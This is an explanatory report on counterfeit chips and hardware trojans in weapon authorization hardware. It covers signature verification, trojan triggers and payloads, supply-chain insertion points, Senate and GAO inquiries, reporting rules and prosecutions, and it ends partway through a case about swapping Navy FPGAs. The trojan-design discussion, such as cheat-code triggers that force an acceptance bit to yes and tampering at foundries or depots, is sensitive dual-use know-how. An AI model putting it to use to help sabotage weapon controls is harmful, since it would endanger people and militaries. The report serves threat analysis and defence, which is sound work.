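# Counterfeit Chips and Hardware Trojans in Weapon Authorization Hardware

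## How an authorization chip works and where its supply chain can fail

An authorization chip on board a weapon checks the digital signature on an order and permits or blocks the action. A digital signature is a string of numbers that a sender computes from a message with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Signed orders matter most for autonomous weapons, where no crew stands between the order and the action. If such a weapon acts only on signed orders and its chip works correctly, whoever controls the signing keys controls the weapon. But several companies, often in several countries, design, make, package and sell the chip, and someone at any of them could deliberately alter the chip or replace it with a counterfeit.

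*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips that enforce rules on AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military runs largely on AI, whoever controls those systems has de facto control of the country. They write that hardware guarantees could then be worth having just to secure the chain of command, including civilian control, but they call enforcement inside weapons speculative.

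The chip can err by permitting an action that no valid order authorizes (a false acceptance) or by blocking one that a valid order authorizes (a false refusal). An altered chip may also leak any secret it holds.

### One order, from receiver to release line

In *WEPWAWET-CORE*, El-Hadedy and Hwu (2026) built a signature checker for spacecraft on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. A command would follow much the same path through a checker in a weapon. Each command arrives as a short text containing the protocol version, sender, receiver, sequence number and action, with the signature at the end.

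A hash function first compresses the message and the public key into a 64-byte digest. Change one letter of the order and the digest comes out completely different. The check proper then uses ML-DSA, the US standard for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The public key consists of a matrix $A$ and a vector $t = As_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are small secret vectors that only the signer has. To sign, the signer picks a random mask $y$, computes $w = Ay$, and hashes the leading digits of $w$ together with the digest. The result determines a challenge $c$. The signature contains that hash and the response $z = y + cs_1$. The verifier computes

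$$Az - ct = Ay - cs_2 = w - cs_2.$$

The leftover term $cs_2$ is small, so it leaves the leading digits of $w$ unchanged. (The real scheme drops some low-order digits of $t$ to save space, and the signature carries a hint that corrects for them.) The verifier hashes the recovered digits together with its own digest of the order and compares the result with the hash in the signature. It also checks that every number in $z$ stays below 130,994 in size. Without that limit, anyone could use ordinary algebra to find a $z$ that fits, without knowing the secret.

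This process takes 214,186 clock cycles, about 0.7 milliseconds, and produces a single yes-or-no bit. El-Hadedy and Hwu's checker rejected a modified message, a modified challenge and an oversized response, and two boards accepted all 3,575 genuine frames they exchanged. A separate check on the sequence number stops an eavesdropper from replaying a recorded command.

In a weapon, the authorization signal has to travel down a release line to a motor, a fuze or a launcher. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commercial drone in which a small, cheap microcontroller handles motor enabling and arming while a faster processor handles navigation. Tampering with the microcontroller could bypass the safety interlocks while the main processor kept working normally. Even a perfect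 signature check gives no protection if some other part drives the release line. Aarne and Petrie leave open the similar problem of how to integrate a control chip so that nobody can simply swap it for an unrestricted one in wartime.

| Part | What would cause a false acceptance | What would cause a false refusal | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash unit | The digest ignores part of the order, so an old signature fits a new command | Any wrong bit in the digest | Nothing, unless the orders are secret |
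| Key store | An attacker's public key replaces the commander's | A stale or damaged key | Nothing from a public key; everything from a shared one |
| Verifier | A missing check, such as the size limit on the response | Almost any arithmetic error | Nothing |
| Comparison | A result stuck at yes | A result stuck at no | Nothing |
| Sequence counter | A counter set back, which lets an old order through again | A counter set too far ahead | Nothing |
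| Release line | A short circuit or another component drives the line | A broken connection | Nothing |

Whether an accidental fault can cause a false acceptance depends on which stage in this table it affects. A random fault in the hash unit, the stored key or the arithmetic produces a mismatch, which leads to refusal. When El-Hadedy and Hwu left one receiver with an out-of-date key, it rejected all 1,219 frames it received. Their software also rejects a frame if the checking hardware is missing or reports an error. To cause a false acceptance in these early stages, somebody has to change them in a particular way. The comparison and the release line lack this protection, because one stuck wire there can cause acceptance as easily as refusal.

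*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on hijacked robot missions, points out that even a faultless signature check shows only that the key holder approved the message and that nobody modified it afterwards, not that the mission is safe or correctly written. Requiring several signatures spreads the trust among more people. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives an example in which several controllers jointly sign the instructions for a search-and-rescue swarm. That helps against a rogue controller, but not against a bad chip on the drone, because the chip still reports the result of the check as a single bit.

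### Why the verifier needs integrity more than secrecy

The last column of the table is nearly empty because of public-key cryptography. According to El-Hadedy and Hwu, the verifier needs no secret but must hold the sender's authentic public key. An enemy who captures the weapon and reads every bit on the chip learns nothing that would help to sign an order. The foundry (the factory that makes the chip) can be allowed to see the key too. The usual worry about cryptographic hardware, that it will leak its key, therefore mostly doesn't apply. The remaining risks are that the chip contains the wrong key or the wrong logic, or that either is changed later.

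A draft from the US standards body NIST, *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), requires assurance of a key's integrity before any use. At a minimum, the user must verify that the key has the right format and came from an authorized source. The draft also limits a public authorization key to two years of use, which is awkward for a weapon with a service life of decades. If the key is fixed permanently in the silicon, an attacker cannot replace it, but the owner cannot retire it either. A rewritable key store lets the owner change the key, but an attacker could try to change it too.

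In El-Hadedy and Hwu's design, a node installs another node's key only if the ground station has signed a certificate for it. Their nodes accepted genuine certificates and rejected copies with a single altered bit. The rest of the scheme depends on the ground station's public key, but in the demonstration that key was an ordinary file that anyone with administrator rights on the node could replace. A version with the key built into the chip's configuration has passed tests only in simulation.

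The weapon must keep a key secret in two cases. One is when orders carry a message authentication code, a short tag that sender and receiver both compute from the same secret key. NIST lists such shared authorization keys alongside public ones. With a shared key, the weapon holds the same key used to authorize orders, so anyone who extracts it can forge them. If a whole fleet shares one key, a single captured weapon or a chip altered to leak the key compromises every weapon in the fleet.

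The other case is a device identity key, which a weapon needs if it must prove which weapon it is or sign its own reports. Anyone who stole that key could impersonate the weapon, for example by falsely reporting it disarmed. The spacecraft nodes hold such keys because they sign as well as verify. In ML-DSA the random mask $y$ must also stay secret, because $z = y + cs_1$ is public and anyone who learns $y$ can work out $s_1$. El-Hadedy and Hwu therefore generate both the key and the randomness inside the FPGA and block the processor from reading them. They searched the accessible memory after signing and found no secrets. They did not evaluate side channels, such as power consumption that varies with the key.

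None of this matters for a weapon that only checks orders against a public key. The chip's contents can be public as long as the chip is authentic and unaltered.

### Counterfeit parts and hardware trojans

The wrong chip can get into a weapon through fraud or through sabotage, and the two behave quite differently once installed.

A counterfeit part is a component sold as something it is not. It may be a used chip sold as new, a lower-grade chip re-marked as a higher grade, a clone, a surplus copy that the factory made without permission, a reject that failed its specification, or a real part with false papers. The seller wants money, usually does not know which machine the part will end up in, and would prefer that it work, since failures bring complaints. When the part does fail, it fails from wear, heat or vibration, at a time nobody chose. In an authorization chip, for the reasons above,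 such failures mostly cause false refusals.

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that makes it depart from its design under conditions the attacker has chosen. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency, requires intent in its definition because an unintended change is equivalent to a random fault. It counts removed and bypassed logic as well as added logic. A chip with a trojan can be new, properly documented and within specification, and it works normally until the attacker's conditions are met. US inquiries have found counterfeits in large numbers, while Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan outside the laboratory. A cloned chip could also carry a trojan and reach the buyer through the same dealers as other counterfeits.

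A trojan normally has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once active. Sisejkovic and colleagues list triggers that include input values, sequences of inputs, internal states, cycle counts, sensor readings and signals from an antenna. A payload may change the chip's function, slow it down, leak data or stop it. Some trojans have no trigger and run all the time, but an attacker would have trouble hiding one in an authorization chip. If it made the chip accept every order, the buyer would discover the problem the first time they tested the chip with a forged order, though they might not think to run that test.

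A trigger that is a particular input value is called a cheat code, and one that is a count of operations or an elapsed time is called a time bomb. Thummala and colleagues made a mild cheat code for an experiment, in firmware rather than silicon. Their microcontroller ran an extra loop only when the first byte of its input had one chosen value out of 256. Random testing would hit that value about once in 256 tries, but it could not feasibly find a trigger many bytes long.

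Cheat codes are a particular problem for authorization chips. The chip has to process every message it receives, including forgeries, because only its check can distinguish them from genuine messages. An attacker within radio range can therefore deliver the code without a hidden antenna. Encrypting the radio link would limit this if a separate, uncompromised chip did the decrypting. The payload can also be tiny, since it only has to force one bit to yes.

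A time bomb is better suited to causing false refusals. It could make weapons from one batch stop accepting orders after a set number of checks or hours. But the attacker can't control the date it goes off, and it may do so during a peacetime exercise, when engineers can take the chip apart.

### Who could change what, from design to repair

Engineers at the company that owns the design first describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, and a rogue employee could add a few malicious lines to that code. The engineers also buy ready-made blocks from other firms. Sisejkovic and colleagues rate an infected block as a low threat at this stage because it has no direct access to the rest of the design. That rating seems too low for an authorization chip, since a purchased signature checker would make the authorization decision by itself.

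Design software then turns the text into a list of logic gates, and the list into a layout, the geometric drawing of the chip. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, studied what an attacker could do by compromising these programs or their libraries. A tampered design tool could insert logic during translation, and a tampered verification tool could fail to detect it. They derived 717 possible attacks from a taxonomy, not from incidents, and rated 60 of them highly feasible. They implemented three of the attacks on open-source tools.

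Many companies hand the translation to an outside design house, which receives the whole design in a readable form. The design house often adds test circuits that expose the chip's internal signals. Manufacturers often encrypt or destroy that access after testing. If they forget, someone with physical access to the chip may be able to use the test circuits to reach the key store or the authorization decision.

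The design house sends the layout file to the foundry, which uses it to make masks, the patterned plates that print the chips, so a change at this stage affects every chip in the production run. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that replaces one standard cell, a ready-made block of a few transistors, with another from the same library. A single foundry employee with access to the files could make the swap, as could an outsider who intercepts the transfer, and the normal production process would carry it into the chips. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design was clean when it left the design house, so their work does not address tampering at earlier stages. During fabrication, staff could also alter the electrical properties of existing transistors without changing the layout.

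After that, the circuit is fixed, and attackers have cruder options. A packaging plant can add a component or an antenna inside the package, or tamper with the pins. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) also lists testing and recycling facilities as potential adversaries. A dishonest test house could pass rejects as good parts, and old chips from a recycler can return to the market as new. Distributors can swap one part for another.

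Depot repair is the last and longest stage of the supply chain. Thummala and colleagues note that replacement parts and firmware updates are common there and that the origin of a part is harder to establish than in first production. They consider depots a likely place for altered firmware, and design or manufacturing the likely place for trojans. This distinction is less clear for an FPGA. A targeted trojan is harder to insert during manufacturing because the foundry need not know what the chip will do, but anyone who can load a new configuration file can replace the chip's logic.

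Sisejkovic and colleagues try to rank most of these stages by effort and impact. Their effort score is the difficulty of understanding the design, from 1 for readable text to 5 for a finished device, halved if the site is untrusted. Their impact score is 1 for a trusted site and 2 for an untrusted one, doubled if the attacker has direct access to the design.

| Who makes the change | Effort | Impact |
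|---|---|---|
| Employee of the design's owner, editing the text | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier of a bought-in block used by the owner | 1 | 1 |
| Employee of an outside design house, editing the text | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, editing the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, altering transistors | 2 | 4 |
| Packaging plant employee | 2 | 2 |
| Distributor or reseller, swapping devices | 2.5 | 2 |

The paper concludes that outside design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. That is plausible, but the formula nearly guarantees this result because it doubles the impact and halves the effort for any site the paper labels untrusted.

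An attacker can add a gate that flips a random wire without understanding the chip, but the effect is unpredictable, and a signature checker damaged this way would usually refuse authorization. To make the chip falsely accept a signature on command, the attacker must find the wire that carries the result among perhaps millions, and must also know that this chip is going into a weapon. For this reason, Sisejkovic and colleagues suspect that a group of conspirators is more likely than a lone saboteur: an insider at the design's owner says what the chip is for, the design house inserts the trojan, the packaging plant adds an antenna, and someone at the final customer installs the part in the right machine. With an authorization chip, the conspirators could leave out the antenna because the weapon already has a radio.

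## What official inquiries found about counterfeit parts in US weapons

Fraud is the best-documented way for a wrong chip to reach a US weapon. In March 2011, Senators Carl Levin and John McCain announced an investigation into counterfeit electronics in the Department of Defense's supply chain. The Senate Armed Services Committee published the results in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. For the same investigation, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as a company and bought parts online. In 2016, GAO checked how well the new reporting rules were working.

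### The Senate inquiry

Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked a number of large defence contractors, and some of the testing companies they used, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. Senator Carl Levin told a hearing in November 2011 that the companies had listed 1,800 cases, covering about a million individual parts. The committee printed the hearing as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). When it released its final report, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) added that more than 650 suppliers had sold the parts.

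The staff then picked about 100 cases and traced each one back from buyer to seller. More than 70 percent led to China, and most of the others led to companies that resold Chinese parts. Britain and Canada were the next most common source countries. These shares describe only the cases the staff picked, so they are weaker evidence about the other 1,700. China refused the staff entry, so they could name sellers in Shenzhen but could not visit the workshops in Guangdong province where, according to Levin, people strip chips from electronic scrap, sand off the markings and print new ones.

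### Parts traced from aircraft to Shenzhen

The Air Force bought the C-27J, a transport aircraft, from L-3 Integrated Systems. L-3 Display Systems, another division of the same group, supplied the cockpit displays through a subcontractor, Alenia Aeronautica. L-3 Display Systems had bought the displays' memory chips from Global IC Trading Group, a California distributor, which had bought them from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen.

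In November 2010, after a chip failed on an aircraft in service, L-3 Display Systems found that the defect rate for that chip had more than tripled to 27 percent. Further tests pointed to counterfeiting. By then the company had put chips from the suspect lot into more than 400 displays, according to the final report as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Levin had earlier said more than 500. Some of the displays were for C-130J and C-17 transports. A failing chip could make the screen go blank.

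Before L-3 bought these chips, Hong Dark selected 18 and sent them to the American distributor for testing. Once those proved authentic, Hong Dark sold more than ten thousand. L-3's rules at the time allowed it to accept the delivery without further independent testing. A seller who picks the sample can pick good parts, and the same trick would work with a batch of altered authorization chips unless the buyer took its own sample from the delivery or tested every chip.

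L-3 Integrated Systems did not tell the Air Force about the suspect parts until September 2011, one day before the committee's staff were due to meet the office in charge of the C-27J. By then, Hong Dark had sold L-3 divisions more than 28,000 parts. L-3 had identified at least 14,000 as suspect and did not know whether the rest were authentic. The Air Force later estimated that about 84,000 suspect parts from Hong Dark had entered the defence supply chain. Some went into assemblies intended for the Excalibur artillery shell and the Stryker Mobile Gun.

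The second case involved the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that Boeing builds from its 737 airliner. In December 2009, an ice detection module failed on Boeing's flight line because a chip had fallen out of its socket. The chip was an out-of-production Xilinx FPGA, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). BAE Systems, which made the module, had bought about 300 of these chips from Tandex Test Labs in California. Tandex had bought them from Abacus Technologies in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen.

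BAE examined the rest of the lot and found dozens of used chips that someone had probably sanded down and re-marked. Some had bent leads, and chips that should have been identical differed in size. In January 2010 BAE told Boeing that the parts were unacceptable and recommended replacing them. Boeing waited until August 2011 to tell the Navy, after the committee had started asking questions, and then mentioned only a "reworked part".

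A used FPGA could run a signature checker like El-Hadedy and Hwu's correctly for months. Xilinx told the committee that such devices may work at first, but that predicting how much longer they will last may be nearly impossible.

A third case involved the infrared system that the Navy's SH-60B helicopter uses to aim Hellfire missiles. The suspect transistors passed from Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen to Pivotal Electronics in Britain, then to E-Warehouse in California, and then to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson threw them out with 72 pounds of surplus stock. The recycler, Technology Conservation Group, thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics, which built them into filters for Raytheon. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee. If the recycler's account is right, no American company in the chain knowingly sold a fake.

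The committee also found suspect memory chips in the mission computers of THAAD missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles. According to the Missile Defense Agency, if the chips had failed, the missile would probably have failed too. The government paid nearly $2.7 million to replace the chips.

In all these examples, the concern was a loss of function, such as a blank screen, a failed infrared sensor or a failed missile. None of the parts controlled whether a weapon could fire, so these cases cannot show how often a worn or re-marked chip would cause a false acceptance rather than the more likely false refusal.

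### GAO's undercover purchases

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how easily an unknown buyer could get fake military parts. GAO invented a company with an owner, employees and a website, and applied to join three online trading platforms. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted its references. When GAO then asked for new parts in their original packaging, 396 vendors made offers, 334 of them in China. GAO bought from the cheapest vendors that gave enough information to complete a sale. All 13 of these vendors were in China.

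| What GAO ordered | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real part numbers, obsolete or rare | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers, with a date later than the last production run | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that had never existed | 4 | Vendors delivered all four, and GAO did not send them for testing |

SMT Corp., an independent laboratory, examined the first two groups with solvents, X-rays and electron microscopes, and opened some of the packages to look at the silicon. Every purchase failed at least three of the seven to nine tests it underwent. The laboratory still called them "suspect" counterfeits because industry standards allow only the original manufacturer to declare a part counterfeit, as Hillman (2011) explained to the committee in *DOD Supply Chain*.

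One type of memory chip that GAO ordered has been used in at least 41 weapon systems, including the Trident submarine. One vendor sent packages that contained a competitor's silicon under the wrong name. Another sent parts with what looked like the right silicon, but they were marked with a date after the manufacturer had stopped shipping the part. A buyer might never notice this second kind of fraud unless the chip wore out early.

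All sixteen parts that GAO bought were fake, but GAO had chosen hard-to-find parts and the lowest prices, and it warned that the sample could not show how common counterfeiting was. For nine of the purchases, no genuine part could have existed, so those orders tested only whether vendors would lie. The other seven tested whether a buyer could get a genuine part, and none of them produced one. The vendors' willingness to supply fakes is still striking. When GAO asked for quotes on a part number it had invented, one vendor offered to supply the part.

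### Cases that companies and agencies did not report

Agencies and contractors use a database called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) to warn each other about bad parts. It received only 271 reports on counterfeits in 2009 and 2010. Even if every report matched one of the committee's 1,800 cases, companies would not have reported about 85 percent of those cases to GIDEP. The Department of Defense did not know about the suspect parts in any of the three aircraft until the committee investigated them.

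A Commerce Department survey published in 2010 reported larger numbers than the committee did. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 39 percent of the 387 companies and defence organisations in the survey had come across counterfeits. Incidents involving electronics alone rose from 3,868 in 2005 to about 9,356 in 2008. These numbers are hard to compare with the committee's, because a Senate case covered more than 500 parts on average and a Commerce incident may have covered far fewer. The rise could reflect better detection or record-keeping as well as more fraud.

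Reporting was mandatory by 2016, but GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) found large gaps in it. GIDEP received 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, more than 90 percent of them from contractors. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none, and told GAO that they relied on their contractors. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, filed nine.

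GAO checked these figures against an internal database that several defence agencies used to record quality problems. Of its 268 entries marked as suspect counterfeits, only 10 had clearly been reported to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of them and had reported one. Before calling a part counterfeit, the agency preferred to wait for a full criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years. In the meantime it listed the part only as failing its specification. One of its officials told GAO that he had taken the training on the reporting rule and disagreed with it.

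Some contractors were reluctant to report suspect parts because they feared that the supplier would sue them if the parts proved genuine, although the law gives them some protection. Almost half of the 526 reports did not name the supplier, which makes it difficult for other companies to search their own stock. Government agencies restricted 29 of their 43 reports to government readers, so contractors who might have bought the same parts could not see them.

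Changes in the total can therefore reflect changes in reporting more than changes in fraud. Five companies filed 225 of the 526 reports. If two or three of them had stopped reporting, the count would have fallen sharply with no change in the number of fakes. Reports fell after 2012, and contractors credited stricter choice of suppliers. GAO also heard that attention from Congress, and an amnesty that let companies file without naming a supplier, had pushed up the earlier numbers. ERAI, which runs a rival database for paying members, argued in 2013 that the fall in GIDEP reports did not show a falling threat, because its own data did not fall in the same way. ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect parts from 2011 to 2015, over seven times the GIDEP total. Its reports are anonymous and include commercial suppliers, and GAO did not check them.

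### The rules on buying and reporting

Congress passed Section 818 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2012 before the committee had finished its report. President Obama signed the act on 31 December 2011, and Section 818 remains the basis of the current rules. The table is based on summaries by GAO and ERAI.

| Date | Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Section 818 | Contractors must buy from trusted suppliers whenever possible, report suspect parts within 60 days and bear the cost of replacing counterfeits. Trafficking in counterfeit military goods becomes a specific crime. |
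| April 2013 | Department of Defense counterfeit policy | Defence agencies must report suspect parts of every kind to GIDEP. |
| May 2014 | Defence purchasing clause | Large contractors must run a system to detect and avoid counterfeit electronics, and must impose the same duty on their subcontractors. |
| Fiscal 2016 and 2017 | Amendments to section 818 | Contractors can recover replacement costs in more situations. "Suppliers that meet anticounterfeiting requirements" replace "trusted suppliers". |
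| December 2019 | Government-wide purchasing rule | The duty to report extends beyond defence contractors and electronics, and covers some serious defects that are not counterfeits. |

The cost rule addressed one of Levin's main complaints, that the taxpayer had paid for the THAAD repair. It soon had exceptions. Under the version GAO described in 2016, a contractor could still charge such costs to the government if the contractor had an approved detection system, the government had supplied the parts, and the contractor had reported the problem within 60 days.

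The 2014 clause had a bigger gap. It applied only to prime contractors large enough to come under federal cost accounting standards, which generally means at least $50 million in government contracts, and it exempted contracts reserved for small businesses. Most of the companies that sold to the Defense Logistics Agency were too small to be covered. The agency tried to compensate by requiring companies in its qualified supplier programmes to report, but the clause was still weakest for the military's purchases of repair parts. This is a problem for authorization chips, because a depot may have to buy a replacement from an independent dealer if the original manufacturer has stopped making the chip.

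The 2019 rule closed part of the reporting gap. Crowell & Moring's *Enhanced Requirement to Report Counterfeit, Suspect Counterfeit, and Nonconforming Goods* (2019) called it a dramatic expansion, because the earlier clause had covered only defence contractors and electronic parts. But the duty to report suspect chips doesn't help with counterfeits that nobody suspects.

GAO's evidence on compliance was mixed. All seven contractors it interviewed in 2015 had systems for detecting counterfeits, and at least three of those systems were older than the 2014 clause. Four of the seven said that subcontractors had resisted the requirements, often because they believed the requirements did not apply to them. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which inspects contractors for the Pentagon, estimated that about 80 percent of the suppliers it reviewed had procedures for tracing parts, and about 70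 percent had procedures for reporting and isolating suspect ones. The figures give little indication of whether suppliers followed these procedures. The agency had not yet reviewed any contracts for compliance with the clause.

Tracing where parts came from was still a problem a decade later. In July 2025, GAO reported that the Department of Defense had not tested how costly and difficult it would be to make suppliers disclose their dependence on foreign sources. GAO cited the department's 2024 industrial strategy, which warned that adversaries could cut off supplies or build "back doors" into their technology. The committee had needed subpoena-level scrutiny from Congress to trace about a hundred cases, far more than a routine purchase gets.

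### Counts for 2024 and 2025

Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* counted 1,055 suspect counterfeit and substandard parts in ERAI's database for 2024, the most since 2015. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counted 748 for the following year, a fall of 29.1 percent. Most of the fall is due to a batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported in May 2024, which raised that year's count. Without that batch, the decline is 7.4 percent.

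About 69 percent of the parts in the 2025 count were suspect counterfeits. The others failed to meet their specifications but showed no clear signs of fraud. Programmable logic, which includes FPGAs, was the most frequently reported type, at more than 15 percent, and Xilinx was the most frequently reported brand. A weapon maker that ran its signature check on an FPGA from an independent dealer would therefore be buying the most frequently reported type of part, although buyers may also inspect these chips more closely than most.

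Obsolete parts made up 60 percent of the 2025 reports, but 36 percent concerned parts still in production. A new weapon designed with current chips is therefore still at risk if someone in the supply chain buys them from an unauthorized dealer to save time or money.

Among the suspect counterfeits of 2025, 24 percent had passed an electrical test and only 12 percent had failed one. Akhoundov concludes that a buyer who ran no other test would have missed almost a quarter of them. The real share is probably higher, because companies often leave passed tests out of their reports. Passing an electrical test is therefore poor evidence that an authorization chip is new, or even that it came from the company whose name is on it.

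Like the older figures, these only count reports. Nobody knows how many genuine parts the same buyers received, or how many counterfeits they installed without noticing. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed about 80 percent of the 2025 reports, while companies that make finished equipment filed less than 1 percent. The reports therefore cannot show how many counterfeits have reached equipment in service, which is closer to what a commander would want to know. The fiscal 2016 defence act ordered a study of counterfeits in such equipment.

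### Whether the inquiries found sabotage

Neither the committee nor GAO reported a part altered for sabotage. The cases they describe are frauds for money, mostly involving old or mislabelled chips. This is some evidence that fraud is much more common than sabotage in the open market, but only weak evidence that sabotage is absent, because nobody was looking for it.

The committee asked companies to list suspected counterfeits, so a trojan in a chip from the original manufacturer would not have been included. Several cases were discovered only because something broke or fell out, which a dormant trojan would not cause. GAO's laboratory looked for false markings, wrong materials and mismatched silicon. None of the nine tests GAO lists involved running the chip or searching it for a hidden trigger.

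The legal definition of a counterfeit part covers more than the inquiries searched for. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* reproduces the August 2024 federal definition, which includes an unauthorized alteration that someone knowingly passes off as an unmodified original. A chip with a hardware trojan could fit that definition, and a contractor who suspected one might have to report it.

The inquiries show how much access a saboteur would have had. Unvetted sellers in Shenzhen got chips into aircraft, and the prime contractors often did not know those sellers existed. But the sellers had little control over where the parts ended up. Thomson's discarded transistors reached a missile targeting system through a scrap dealer, a route no saboteur could have planned on. An attacker trying to reach an authorization chip through the same market would need to know which part number the weapon used and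 when its maker or repair depot was buying.

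## Prosecutions for fake military chips, and what a fake part does

Some of the people US prosecutors charged knew where their chips were going, unlike the sellers the Senate committee traced. Peter Picone, who ran two small parts companies in Massachusetts, admitted he knew his fakes were meant for the Navy's nuclear submarines.

| Defendant | Parts | Buyers and intended use | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
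| Stephanie McCloskey, VisionTech | Chips with false markings | The Navy and contractors, for missiles, aircraft and radar | 38 months, October 2011 |
| Peter Picone | Chips with the false marks of about 35 manufacturers | Contractors supplying the Navy's submarines | 37 months, October 2015 |
| Daofu Zhang, Xianfeng Zuo and Jiang Yan | Eight fake Xilinx FPGAs | An undercover agent, to replace chips stolen from Navy stock | 15 months each for Zhang and Zuo, about 12 for Yan |
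| Rogelio Vasquez, PRB Logics | Old or discarded chips, re-marked as new | Defence contractors, for military use | 46 months, 2019 |
| Onur Aksoy | Network equipment with false Cisco labels | The armed forces, hospitals and schools | 78 months, May 2024 |

### How the sellers passed off their fakes

VisionTech Components, a small broker in Florida, took in about $15.8 million from counterfeit chips between 2007 and 2009. Its owner, Shannon Wren, told employees to say that the chips came from manufacturers in Europe, but about 95 percent of the company's suppliers were in China and Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Pleads Guilty* (2010). Some chips arrived dirty, and employees rubbed the leads with large erasers to make them look new. The company's standard certificate of conformance had the signature of a "Quality Representative",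 but VisionTech employed no engineer or quality expert.

When customers complained that the chips were fake or did not work, VisionTech sent replacements or refunds. The refunds came to more than $1 million in three years. The Center for Public Integrity's *Counterfeit chips plague Pentagon weapons systems* reports that customs officers seized VisionTech's imports 35 times, but waived one fine and cut another from $124,530 to less than $19,000. Prosecutors brought charges after BAE Systems and other contractors complained and undercover agents bought two lots of fakes. Wren died before his trial, so only McCloskey, his administrator, went to prison.

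Raytheon had bought 1,500 of VisionTech's memory chips through another broker for the targeting system of an anti-radar missile, and discovered the fraud when it tested some assembled circuits. BAE's chips were for aircraft computers that identify hostile planes. The Justice Department did not claim that any of these parts had reached a weapon. But VisionTech had sold hundreds of thousands of fakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011). The prosecutor told the court that nobody had been able to trace the thousands of sales to see whether anyone had died.

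Picone bought fake chips worth millions of dollars from China and Hong Kong between 2007 and 2012. The counterfeited brands included Xilinx, the maker of the FPGAs in the P-8A case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Sentenced to 37 Months in Prison*. Agents found 12,960 counterfeits when they searched his home and business in April 2012. He had to forfeit 35,870 chips according to the Justice Department's announcement, but 12,960 according to The Day's *Massachusetts man sentenced for selling counterfeit components to military contractors* (2015). His was one of the first convictions under the new law against trafficking in counterfeit military goods, according to the Juneau Empire's *Prosecutions highlight bid to clean up defense supply chain*.

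Vasquez bought old or discarded chips from Chinese suppliers and sold them as new. The chips came with fresh paint, counterfeit logos and altered date and lot codes, as In Compliance Magazine's *Businessman Receives Prison Sentence for Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* reports.

Aksoy's suppliers modified older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of which previous owners had thrown away, to pass as new and more expensive models. Cisco's software checks that it is running on authentic hardware. The counterfeiters often added components to get around that check, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), because a device that fails it is hard to sell. The modified hardware then passed a security check it should have failed, which is close to a false acceptance. A weapon maker that relies on a similar check to prove that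 its authorization chip is real should expect counterfeiters to try to get around it.

Between 2014 and 2022, customs seized about 180 shipments addressed to Aksoy's companies, and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop. He had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. Agents did not search his warehouse until July 2021. Investigators found his equipment in classified information systems and in platforms supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber.

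Three prosecutions from 2026 involve goods other than chips, or parts that the published accounts do not describe as chips. In April, a judge sentenced the owner of a defence manufacturer to two years in prison for supplying cheaper, nonconforming parts under 148 contracts (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Contractor Gets 2 Years In Prison For $829K Fraud*). In June, four contractors pleaded not guilty to charges described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Contractors Indicted For Wire Fraud And Money Laundering* (2026). In November, prosecutors announced charges accusing a Texas man of selling the Army counterfeit ammunition, weapon lights and optics (Roza, 2026, *Man accused of stolen valor in scheme to sell Chinese-made weapon optics*).

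### The plan to swap FPGAs in Navy stock

In July 2015 Jiang Yan, a parts trader from Shenzhen, offered an American contact $37,000 each for 22 military-grade Xilinx chips. The contact was an undercover agent who had already bought 45 fake Intel processors from him, supposedly for submarines. The Register's *Chinese chap in the clink for trying to swap US Navy FPGAs* (2016) identifies the Xilinx parts as FPGAs. These parts tolerate radiation, which makes them useful in missiles and surveillance satellites.

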